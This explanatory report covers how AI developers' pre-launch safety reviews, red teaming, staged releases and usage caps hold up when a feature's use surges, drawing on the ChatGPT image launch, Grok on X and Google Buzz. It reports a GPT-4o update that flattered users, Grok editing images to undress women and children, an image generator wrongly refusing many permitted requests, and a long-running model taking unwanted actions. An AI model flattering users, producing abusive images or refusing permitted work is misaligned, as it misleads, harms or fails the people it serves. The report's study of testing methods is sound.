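# Safety review of new AI features when adoption suddenly surges

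## What a pre-launch review checks and how a surge strains it

Before releasing a new feature, an AI developer normally carries out a pre-deployment review, made up of tests, expert judgements and approvals that the feature must pass. The reviewers have to guess how people will use the feature and how many will. Sometimes they badly underestimate the number, and use surges within hours or days. Millions of people are then using a feature that its developer still knows mainly from tests.

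OpenAI went through such a surge in March 2025. On Tuesday the 25th it gave ChatGPT's paying subscribers a new image generator, and many of them used it to redraw photographs in the style of the Japanese animation studio Studio Ghibli. OpenAI had meant to give free users access the same day, but they had to wait until the 27th. Nolan reported in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral image-generation AI is 'melting' OpenAI's GPUs* (2025) that by Friday Altman, the chief executive, had announced temporary limits because "our GPUs are melting". GPUs are the chips that run the model. On 31 March a million people signed up in one hour. Fortune (2025) noted that ChatGPT had needed five days to reach its first million users. Orosz reported in *Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images* (2025) that users generated 700 million images in the first week.

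### The parts of a review

OpenAI described its pre-launch review procedure in May 2025, after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a candidate model first goes through automated tests, which use fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Staff can repeat these tests quickly to compare a new version with the old one, but the tests cover only what someone thought to include.

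Experienced staff also talk to the model to judge whether it behaves as intended and to catch problems that scores miss. OpenAI informally calls these sessions "vibe checks". Some testers felt that the April 2025 update was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because it had scored well and trial users favoured it.

Safety tests can block a launch. Most of OpenAI's looked for harm done by malicious users, and others covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The company also measured hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception, but mainly to track progress, so a bad result would not by itself have stopped a release. After the April failure, it promised to treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

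In red teaming, people deliberately attack the system to find out what they can make it do. OpenAI uses it for its most advanced models and for "risky new product surfaces", meaning new places or ways for people to use a model. The last check is an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the developer compares their ratings and habits with everyone else's. An A/B test is good at showing what users like, but it will show harm only if the developer has chosen a measure that changes when harm occurs.

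For the gravest risks, such as help with biological weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has an internal Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs a broadly similar review. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) also describes tests for bias and sessions in which outside specialists in areas such as terrorism or child safety probe the company's usage rules. By November 2026, OpenAI was presenting pre-release tests as one of several layers of protection. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* also covers containment during research, monitoring of internal use, and protections after public release.

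A pass in such a review applies to the particular set of prompts tested, and a different set can give a different result. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the safety document for the image generator launched in March 2025, reports that the full set of safeguards kept 97.1% of cases within policy on prompts derived from outside red teamers, but 93.2% on prompts meant to resemble real use. On the red teamers' prompts, the full system also wrongly refused 14.4% of permitted requests. Switching off the chat model's own refusals cut that to 5.9% but let slightly more violations through.

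The scores for the newer image models look better, though they come from a different test. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that the main model showed the user an unsafe image for 1.09% of prompts written to provoke one, compared with 1.64% for its predecessor. The difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI cautions that these prompts are deliberately hard and do not reflect how often such requests arise in ordinary traffic. Multiplying 1.09% by the number of daily users therefore would not give a count of harmful images.

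### Why a feature differs from a model

A model is the trained system that turns an input into an output. A feature is the model together with the inputs users may give it, the places where they can reach it, and the people who see the result. Each of those places (an app, a website, a reply on a social network, a programming interface) is an access point. A developer can change the permitted inputs, the access points, or the audience without changing the model, and these changes also change the risk.

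OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and opened the model's image abilities to users later. The image launch did not trigger new evaluations under the *Preparedness Framework*, which concerns catastrophic capabilities, but OpenAI listed new risks in the addendum. The feature could alter photographs that users supplied, and the results could pass for real photographs. Without controls, it could change pictures in ways that hurt the people in them. A survey of user satisfaction would miss any of those people who weren't users.

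A change of access point can be even smaller. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, could already edit pictures posted on the social network X, but users of the mobile app had to press and hold an image to open a menu with the command. In late December 2025 X's website added a button that appeared when the mouse passed over a picture, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025). The feature was on by default, with no way to opt out, as PetaPixel reported in *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025). By 9 January 2026 xAI had restricted the feature on X after an outcry over images edited to undress women and children. The sequence suggests that the button increased use, but the feature's growing notoriety over the same weeks could also have drawn people in.

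X also gave Grok's pictures an audience. A harmful picture made in a private chat stays there until somebody shares it, but when Grok posts a picture as a reply, the picture and the request that produced it are public at once, and other users can copy the wording. The European Commission is accordingly investigating whether X assessed the risks of deploying Grok's functions into its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

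Reviewers can catch this kind of risk if they test the feature in the form people will use. Before launching a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam, and built new detection methods and a way to switch it off for suspect accounts.

### Four strains

**Volume.** Suppose that use number *i* of a feature goes wrong with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is then

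1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p<sub>n</sub>*).

A rare failure becomes more likely to appear as use grows, even if the model doesn't change. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of at least one failure across all uses the aggregate risk. If a failure occurs once in a million uses, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 0.1% chance of showing it. A million uses have a 63% chance, and 700 million uses would contain 700 cases on average. Jones and colleagues note that test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while developers' systems answer billions a day. A small trial can therefore go well and still reveal little about the full launch.

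How much this matters depends on how harmful each failure is. A surge doesn't change the failure rate, which is the main concern when a failure is just a clumsy answer. But when a single failure would be a disaster, each additional use makes a disaster more likely. Larger tests help only up to a point. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model and had the new model write the next reply, to estimate how often it would misbehave after release. But they note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

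**Unfamiliar use.** A surge also brings people and purposes that the testers never sampled. Use in India shot up when free users got the image generator, and OpenAI's chief operating officer called the country ChatGPT's fastest-growing market (Business Standard, *'India is now our fastest-growing market', says OpenAI COO on ChatGPT boom*). Altering uploaded photographs was one of the new risks and became a large part of the craze. The addendum's test of realistic scenarios used written prompts, but OpenAI did test uploads in its automated red teaming.

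Some evidence suggests that a changing mix of uses only moderately worsens forecasts. When Williams and colleagues analyzed their errors for GPT-5.4, they found that most of the large ones came from flaws in the simulation. If the simulation had matched the live system perfectly, the worst remaining estimate would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Public conversations from 2023 and 2024 also gave usable, if weaker, predictions for models released years later. These results are reassuring for a developer replacing one chat model with the next, but not for one launching a new feature. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model lets people do, and they left out conversations with file attachments. A developer launching photo editing for the first time also has no past edits to replay.

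Safety checks also need computing power. In the 2025 image generator, the chat model could refuse a request, classifiers (small models that sort content into allowed and forbidden) could block the prompt, and a separate reasoning model inspected the finished picture. Ten times as many images therefore need roughly ten times as much checking, just when chips have run short. Anthropic describes a similar limit in ordinary operation, where its classifiers must process trillions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) without using much extra computing power.

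A surge also leaves a company short of staff. Orosz reports that OpenAI's engineers rebuilt the image system over a few days and nights while colleagues kept the old one running. On 1 April Altman told users to expect delayed releases, slow service and "stuff to break", in a post that NDTV reproduced. Under that strain, a company has fewer people free to read complaints or examine odd outputs, and it may be tempted to lighten the checks. The temptation to lighten checks is an inference from how they work; the engineers described giving up speed.

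A surge adds pressure to keep a feature open. Delaying a launch loses the developer money and hurts its pride but takes nothing away from users, whereas closing a feature a week into a surge takes it away from millions of people. OpenAI's engineers already had a rule of thumb for overload, which was to keep the service available and let it slow down. That rule makes sense for overloaded servers, but if the problem is harmful output, keeping the service available exposes more people to it.

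Pressure from managers and rivals can also discourage a company from pausing a feature. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* cites four employees who said that the version of GPT-4o that did best in the A/B test of April 2025 was one that users were more likely to return to daily. That October, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competitive pressure, with a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not rise, The Decoder reported. This evidence does not show that a manager kept a dangerous feature open to hit a target, but it does show that the people who decide whether to pause a feature have a strong interest in keeping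 it available.

### What it would mean for a safeguard to hold up

No single measure eases all these strains. A daily limit on images, for example, reduces volume and frees chips, but it doesn't address uses that nobody tested. Staged release, usage caps and policy-change review provide most of the protection. A safeguard deserves credit only if there is some reason to think that the harm would have been worse without it.

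In a staged release, the developer gives the feature to successively larger groups and decides after each one whether to continue. This works if the early group uses the feature much as later groups will, if each stage lasts long enough for failures to surface, and if the developer actually stops expanding when it finds problems. It worked at OpenAI in 2026, when limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). However, no outside users were waiting for the model, so the case provides little evidence of how staging works in a surge. The delay for free users in March 2025 is not a success of this kind either, because OpenAI was waiting for capacity.

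A usage cap limits who may use a feature, how often, or how much. Developers often set caps to protect their servers, but a cap that does this can still fail as a safety measure. For example, Altman promised free users three images a day, which limits the total but doesn't stop someone from making a single abusive image. A cap works as a safety measure if it reduces harm as well as load, applies at every access point, and stays in place until the developer has a lasting fix. The restriction on Grok in January 2026 didn't cover every access point. Non-subscribers could no longer make images on X but could still do so in the separate Grok app, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

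A developer's content policy sets out what a feature may produce and what it must refuse. A policy-change review checks a proposed change before the developer loosens or tightens those rules. The review works if the developer tests the new rule separately before it reaches users, counts both harmful outputs and wrongful refusals, and still runs the test when the public is angry and the change looks obvious. OpenAI replaced its near-total block on images of public figures with a narrower rule at the March 2025 launch, so any problems caused by the looser rule resulted from a choice made before the surge.

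### A record that favours failures

Public documents about these safeguards mostly cover the cases that went wrong. Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. It published its long account of the review because one of those updates failed, and it had not proactively announced that update. Regulators investigate harm, and reporters write about public outcry. When a review stage stops a bad feature, the only record may be an internal message.

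Surges that go well are sometimes written up, but the accounts tend to focus on infrastructure. Orosz's launch statistics for the image generator cover new users, images and sign-ups per hour, but not abusive images, wrongful refusals or complaints. We can therefore infer very little about how well the safeguards worked from the fact that the servers ran smoothly that week. Documented cases can show how a safeguard fails and sometimes why, but we can't calculate a failure rate from them because nobody outside the companies knows how many launches to divide by.

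## How much to test before a launch that may go viral

A developer can test a feature 10,000 times without a failure and still have some 200,000 failures in the first week of a surge. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n* when *n* independent tests produce no failures.

The rule comes from the chance of a clean run. If each use fails with probability *p*, all *n* tests pass with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

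(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. It could also be higher, but then the chance of a clean run would have been less than 5%.

Ten thousand clean tests therefore give an upper bound of 3 failures in 10,000 uses. More than 130 million people made 700 million images with the ChatGPT generator in its first week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025). For that many images, the upper bound is 210,000 failures. Lowering it to 100 would take 21 million clean tests.

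In general, a developer that expects *N* uses and will accept at most *F* failures needs to run 3*N*/*F* tests without a failure. If use turns out to be 50 times the forecast, the developer has run a fiftieth of the tests it needed. The table compares the 700 million images with a hypothetical launch one-fiftieth the size.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures allowed in 14 million uses | Failures allowed in 700 million uses |
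|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 42,000 | 2,100,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 4,200 | 210,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 42 | 2,100 |
| 21,000,000 | 1 in 7,000,000 | 2 | 100 |

Generating 21 million test images may be feasible, since ChatGPT's users made that many about every five hours during the first week. Judging them is harder, because an automated grader that wrongly flags one safe image in 1,000 would leave about 21,000 for people to check. A grader that misses half of the real failures also doubles the upper bound on the failure rate.

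A single failure in *n* tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*. Engineers will usually fix the problem and run the same prompts again, but passing the second time is weak evidence because they designed the fix around those prompts. They need new prompts to test whether the fix works more generally.

### Cheaper ways to measure rare failures

Researchers have found ways to estimate rare failure rates with far fewer tests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by showing how much a single try can miss, using 313 harmful requests and five small open models. When asked once, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When sampled 10,000 times per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, and Qwen to 64%. These rare failures matter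 in a surge because thousands of people may copy the same popular prompt.

To avoid sampling 10,000 answers every time, Angell and colleagues built a less safe version of each model by shifting its internal activations. They sampled from that version, where harmful answers are common, and weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the altered one. The weighted average estimates the original model's failure rate. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

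Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimated lower failure rates. They amplified failures by working against the change that safety training had made to a model, measured the higher rate, and extrapolated back to the unamplified rate. Of their 41 estimates, 37 came within a factor of three of direct measurements. With about 1,000 labelled runs and an unlabelled scan that takes little compute, they estimated failure rates of around 1 in 100,000, which can take hundreds of thousands of runs to measure directly.

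That is still too coarse for the example above, where a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 7,000 failures in 700 million images, 70 times the target. Jones and colleagues extrapolate further. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to cause a failure, then use the riskiest prompts to predict how likely the worst prompt in a larger set is to cause one. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But they checked forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in volume, and going from 10,000 tests to 700 million uses is a 70,000-fold increase. All three teams also worked with text, so a developer would have to adapt and check their methods before relying on them for images.

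### When users differ from the test

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of what users will do, but no such sample exists before a launch. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 clean tests involved editing an uploaded photograph. The bound for photo editing alone is then about 3 in 100. If photo editing makes up a fifth of 700 million uses, as many as 4.2 million edits could fail, which is 20 times the figure the developer would get by treating all uses alike.

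A developer can reduce this problem by dividing expected use into types and testing each one separately, including those it expects to be rare, but it can't do this for a use that nobody has thought of. Wording matters too, since Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rephrasing, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Some users also try to cause failures, and Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt to the model. They didn't study what happens when real prompts differ from test prompts.

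OpenAI's safety document for the 2025 image generator allows a partial comparison between a test and a surge. It contains three overall tests and a breakdown by type of harm. These are the results with every safeguard switched on:

| Test | Prompts | Kept within policy | Permitted requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside red teamers, overall | thousands | 97.1% | 14.4% |
| Automated red teaming, overall | thousands | 97.5% | 17.0% |
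| Realistic scenarios | not stated | 93.2% | 0.7% |
| Erotic content, human prompts | 364 | 97.9% | 11.6% |
| Erotic content, automated prompts | 927 | 99.2% | 14.1% |
| Violent, abusive or hateful images, human prompts | 1,266 | 95.2% | 20.5% |
| Violent, abusive or hateful images, automated prompts | 1,627 | 96.8% | 17.9% |
| Instructions for illicit activities, human prompts | 25 | 99.9% | 4.1% |
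| Instructions for illicit activities, automated prompts | 309 | 97.7% | 5.2% |

The best score in the table, 99.9%, comes from the smallest test, which used 25 prompts. One failure would have lowered the score to 96%, so 99.9% implies there were none. But no failures in 25 prompts is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11%. The automated test on the same subject used 309 prompts and found about seven failures.

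The 93.2% is harder to interpret. OpenAI drew its realistic scenarios from its safety categories, so the score more plausibly describes sensitive requests than all requests. If it described all requests, the remaining 6.8% would mean 48 million violations in the first week, which seems far too high given how many people were making harmless requests, such as turning holiday photos into cartoons. The score can't be converted into a number of failures without knowing what share of all requests were sensitive, and OpenAI didn't publish that.

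OpenAI had measured only some of what users then did. The Ghibli craze drew on the work of Hayao Miyazaki, the studio's best-known director, whose open disdain for AI-generated art Fortune noted. OpenAI had added a refusal for requests to imitate a living artist, but it published no test results for that refusal, and users could ask for the studio's style without naming Miyazaki. Whether to allow studio styles was a policy choice, and a test with studio names as well as artists' names would at least have raised that question before launch.

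OpenAI published figures for one check that family photographs would have triggered often. At launch, it barred users from editing realistic photographs of children and relied on a classifier to recognise them. The classifier caught 97% of the 1,113 such photographs in the test set and missed about 33. If users had uploaded 10 million, it would have missed about 300,000 at the same rate. Most of those would have been harmless, and the separate checks for sexual content would still have applied. OpenAI had set the classifier to treat doubtful cases as children, and about a fifth of the images it labelled as realistic photographs of children were something else.

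None of this shows that the safeguards did worse during the surge than in the tests. Nobody outside OpenAI can make that comparison without a count of the images that broke its rules.

### Testing by severity

Since no developer can run enough random tests for every harm, it makes sense to first rank the harms and decide how many failures of each kind to tolerate. Thousands of random tests are enough to measure a common nuisance such as garbled text in a picture. For a serious harm that affects one person at a time, a developer might run a million automated tests concentrated on the riskiest uses.

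For the worst harms, even one failure is too many, and random testing is impractical. Keeping the bound to a tenth of a failure in 700 million uses would take 21 billion tests without a failure. The developer should instead have skilled people and automated tools search for failures, as OpenAI's red teamers did. The developer can fix what they find but can't estimate a failure rate from it, because attackers don't choose prompts at random. Jones and colleagues point out that automated searches can also find failures so rare that no user would ever encounter them, and miss others by looking in the wrong place.

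Sometimes the developer can remove a risky function instead of estimating how often it will fail. OpenAI did this when it barred edits to photographs of children at launch and put off deciding whether it could allow them safely. The classifier that enforces the ban can still miss a photograph, but the ban removes much of the risk.

A clean safety record also applies only to the version that produced it. OpenAI has continuously retrained the safety model behind its image tools since 2025, and in ChatGPT Images 2.0 that model checks both the input and the finished picture. Each change can fix old failures and introduce new ones, so the developer has to repeat at least the tests for severe harms.

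### Writing a surge scenario

A surge scenario is a written estimate of what would happen if a new feature drew far more use than planned. It should give figures for total use, the mix of uses, the share of results that become public, and the work that reaches human reviewers. Simple arithmetic can then show, before launch, whether the reviewers could keep up. Suppose a developer expects 10 million images in the first week and one complaint per 50,000 images, or 200 complaints. At 50 times the volume, there would be 10,000 complaints, and a team that can read 1,000 a day would end the week 3,000 behind.

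Traffic after a launch can realistically reach 50 times the target. Niantic released the mobile game Pokémon GO in waves from 6 July 2016, starting with Australia and New Zealand. Stone (2016), in *Bringing Pokémon GO to life on Google Cloud*, reports that the planners' worst case was roughly five times their target for player traffic, but actual traffic reached 50 times the target. Stone worked for Google, which was advertising its cloud service, but the figures don't make anyone's forecasting look good.

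Niantic had estimated a worst case and paid for enough servers to handle it. Phil Keslin, its technology chief, later said that Australia and New Zealand should have supplied 4% of the expected traffic but reached half of the worst case after one day, according to Data Center Dynamics. Using Stone's ratio, that is about 60 times what Niantic had expected from the two countries. The overload made the game unreliable for a week or two and led Niantic to pause its international rollout, according to Business Insider's *The insane crush on Pokemon Go servers was 50 times worse*.

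Niantic and Google put the lasting fix in place before the launch in Japan later that month. They made room for more than a thousand extra machines and replaced the system that spread traffic among them. Three times as many new players signed up as in the US launch two weeks earlier, and Stone says the Japan launch went without incident.

The Pokémon GO launch provides evidence about forecasts and servers but no direct evidence about harmful content, and its remedy doesn't work as well for AI features. Google could add machines after the surge began, but a developer can't take back a harmful image that has already spread. A developer of an AI feature therefore also needs a plan for use that exceeds its worst-case forecast.

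One such plan is to calculate how much use the tests can support. Rearranging the earlier formula shows that *n* clean tests support *nF*/3 uses if the developer can tolerate *F* failures. A million clean tests and a tolerance of 50 failures would support about 17 million uses. The developer in the example can go ahead with its planned 10 million images, but it should decide before launch what it will do if use reaches 17 million. It might limit new sign-ups, switch off the riskiest function, or keep use from growing while it gathers more evidence. The threshold should be lower if the tests match real use poorly.

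Live use can supply some of that evidence. If reviewers check a random 30,000 edits made by actual users and find no failures, the bound for editing falls to 1 in 10,000. Jones and colleagues suggest using their forecasts during a deployment to estimate how much longer it can continue at low risk. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) proposes a related measure, the number of answers a prompt is likely to yield before an unsafe one appears, and suggests it as a basis for usage limits.

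Most features never go viral, and preparing each one for a fiftyfold surge could waste money and delay useful products. That is a good argument against running 21 million tests before every launch, but a weaker one against a written usage threshold for further testing, which takes little effort unless use reaches it. Harms that would be unacceptable even once are an exception, because waiting for a surge before testing more means accepting the first failure.

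### Is testing time shrinking?

A developer with enough chips can run a million automated tests in days, but people need weeks to invent new attacks and read strange outputs. A shorter testing period therefore limits the search for severe and unfamiliar failures most.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days (summarised in Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023. Some testers of newer models got less than a week, and one called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Financial Times's sources also said that OpenAI had run specialised misuse tests, which involve extra training and outside experts, only on older and less capable models. They also objected that testers sometimes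 received an unfinished version of a model.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the unfinished versions were nearly identical to the final ones. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The efficiency argument is reasonable for tests that a machine can run and grade. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included a forecast of misbehaviour based on simulating the company's own internal coding traffic. Automation does less to answer the complaint that OpenAI hadn't run some misuse tests on its newer models.

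Public records show that outside testing periods have been short but have not become steadily shorter. The most convenient collection of these records is *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had six days with o1-preview in September 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It had three weeks with o3 and o4-mini. The Financial Times had reported that testers got o3 for days, so access may have differed between testers. METR also had three weeks with GPT-5 in August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) likewise puts the longest continuous outside access to that model at two to three weeks.

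The six-month figure for GPT-4 may make the drop look larger than it was. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before launch, but didn't say how long each had access to the model.

Outside evaluators again had little time in 2026. SecureBio, which works on biological threats, tested versions of GPT-5.5 for eight days in April. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of that model because the experiments it wanted to run would have taken too long. miclchen notes that, under a European code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations.

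Testers in several places reported similar problems in July. Some had days to test where they once had weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), and many shared a single connection with a limit on requests. Both constraints reduce the number of test runs, which limits how rare a failure testers can rule out. At one request every two seconds, a week of uninterrupted testing yields about 300,000 runs. If none of them fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 100,000, with 95% confidence.

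The Financial Times reported in August that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Neither account shows how many days of testing a new model gets. A 2026 US order calls for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before other trusted partners receive them, but R&D World describes the arrangement as voluntary.

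Competition explains the short testing periods better than surges do. The Financial Times' sources attributed them to competition from Google, Meta and xAI. The dates also count against a surge, because METR's six days with o1-preview and seven with GPT-4.5 both came before the image craze of March 2025. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, gave Axios another reason, that outside testers depend on companies' goodwill and can't insist on more time. All of this evidence concerns general-purpose models, and mostly outside testers. OpenAI hasn't said how long it tested the image generator. A surge could still shorten testing of a company's next release, but no tester in these accounts describes that happening.

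## Releasing a feature in stages

A staged release gives a feature to a small group first, so that they can discover some of the uses that pre-launch tests didn't cover.

Staged release in AI goes back to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions. It released a larger one in May, a third in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), in November. Each stage gave everyone a stronger model, whereas a staged release today usually gives the same model to gradually more people. The model also usually runs on the developer's own servers, so OpenAI can switch off a ChatGPT feature after releasing it, which it could not do with copies of GPT-2 that people had downloaded.

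### Who joins at each stage

Staff usually get a new feature first. They can describe a problem precisely, and the developer can cut off their access without disappointing a customer. OpenAI reported that when it let some employees use its long-running model in 2026, the model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. But staff know how the product is meant to work, rarely try to abuse it, and tend to resemble one another.

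Invited testers come from outside the company, and the developer can choose people who differ from its staff in ways such as language, job or age. There are usually few of them. They also know that someone is watching, so they are unlikely to show how people would misuse the feature.

An opt-in trial is open to any user who volunteers. It brings in more people, and volunteers often explain what they dislike. But they are enthusiasts, who tolerate faults that would drive others away, and the people a feature might harm may be slower to try it.

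If a developer releases a feature to a small random share of users, that group will resemble the existing users, and the developer can compare it with everyone else in an A/B test. But the group can't represent people who have yet to sign up, and in a surge those newcomers may soon outnumber existing users. Participants who don't know they have a new version also have less reason to report that it seems odd.

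In March 2025, paying users were the first to get ChatGPT's image generator. Paying users tend to use a feature heavily, which exposes faults that appear only after many uses. The developer also has their payment details, so a banned user finds it harder to come back. Someone using a free account for a prank may behave quite differently from paying users.

Opening a feature in selected countries lets the developer see the whole mix of users, including those who don't pay, and how the feature spreads among friends. Niantic could see within a day of launching Pokémon GO in Australia and New Zealand that it had badly underestimated demand. But a problem that depends on a particular language, law or local election won't appear until the feature reaches the place where it applies.

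The rarest failures and the most determined attackers may appear only once everyone has access. General release is therefore also a stage, provided the developer keeps monitoring the feature and can still roll it back.

Few launches use all seven groups, and the order can vary. For example, a developer might run a random trial straight after the staff stage.

### What a small trial can detect

Suppose 10,000 people use a new feature every day for three days. The trial then covers 30,000 user-days, where a user-day is one person's use on one day.

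If a harm occurs on average once per 100,000 user-days, the chance of at least one case during the trial's 30,000 user-days is 1 − 0.99999<sup>30,000</sup>, or about 26%. The trial will therefore probably end without a case. If the developer then gives the feature to 100 million daily users, the same harm will occur about 1,000 times a day.

The table gives the chance of at least one case for trials of different sizes.

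| Trial | User-days | Harm once per 10,000 user-days | Harm once per 100,000 | Harm once per 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 users for 3 days | 3,000 | 26% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 users for 3 days | 30,000 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 10,000 users for 30 days | 300,000 | nearly 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000,000 users for 3 days | 3,000,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 95% |

These are the chances that a harm happens, but the developer also has to find out about it. If only one victim in ten complains, and nothing else would reveal the harm, the 26% chance that it happens becomes a 3% chance that the developer finds out.

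Harms that already occur without the new feature are even harder to detect. Suppose a harm occurs once per 10,000 user-days with the old version and twice as often with the new one. In the three-day trial, the developer would expect six cases among the 10,000 people with the new version and three in a comparison group of the same size. But that difference has a standard deviation of √(6 + 3), or 3, so the developer would struggle to distinguish the doubling from chance. In a trial four times as large, the developer would expect 24 cases and 12, but the difference would still reach the usual threshold for statistical significance only about half the time.

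Counting in user-days also doesn't distinguish the number of users from the length of a trial. Thirty thousand people for one day and a thousand people for a month both make 30,000 user-days, but only the month-long trial can reveal a harm that takes two weeks of daily use to develop. Emotional dependence on a chatbot may develop this slowly. Adding users to a three-day trial doesn't help, because none of them will have used the feature for long enough. Developers can instead keep a random share of users on the old version for months after launch and compare the two groups later. This can detect a slow harm, but only after most users have had the new version for months.

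Trials also tend to miss harm to people who don't use the feature, such as someone whose photograph a stranger has altered. User ratings leave these people out. An A/B test compares users who have the feature with users who don't, but the person in the photograph could be in either group or neither, so the test may show no difference however much harm the feature does. To find this harm, a developer has to inspect a sample of what the feature produces and give outsiders a way to complain.

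### Google Buzz, 2010

Google launched Buzz, a social network built into its email service Gmail, on 9 February 2010. Buzz automatically had users follow the people they emailed and chatted with most, and it showed those connections on their Google profile pages. Boulton (2010) reported in *Google Buzz Privacy Backlash Not Anticipated, Google Says* that several users noticed this within 24 hours.

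According to the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, thousands of people complained that Buzz had displayed their contacts to others. These contacts included former spouses, patients, students, employers and competitors. A doctor's list could have revealed the names of patients who had never opened Buzz.

Google had tested Buzz on its more than 20,000 employees. But Buzz's product manager, Todd Jackson, told the BBC that the company had skipped its Trusted Tester program, which gives unreleased products to employees' friends and family.

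Google had enough testers, but they were employees rather than a random sample of users. If one user in 1,000 urgently needed to hide a contact, 20,000 randomly chosen users would have included about 20 such people. Google's employees probably wrote mostly to colleagues and had little reason to hide whom they worked with. Friends and family would have included more people with something to lose, although they might not have spotted the problem, and Google might not have listened.

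Tens of millions of people tried Buzz in its first 48 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google apologizes to users who say Buzz is intrusive* (2010). Gmail had 176 million users at the time. The privacy problem predated the surge, because Google had chosen the default settings and the enormous audience before launch. But the surge meant that millions of people could encounter the problem before Google could fix it.

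Google first made the privacy controls easier to find. On Saturday 13 February, four days after launch, it apologised and said that Buzz would stop automatically following people's frequent contacts and would suggest people to follow instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google makes more changes to Buzz to address privacy concerns* (2010). This was the lasting fix for automatic following, but it didn't help anyone whose former spouse had already seen their contacts.

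Bradley Horowitz, the Google vice president in charge of Buzz, told Boulton that Google didn't think it right to develop such a product "under wraps" and release it finished, and preferred to improve it quickly in dialogue with users. This is a reasonable way to decide where a button should go, since users can put up with a badly placed button for a week, but a poor way to find out whether a default setting exposes private information. Google could also have had much of that dialogue with a few thousand outsiders before releasing Buzz to tens of millions of people.

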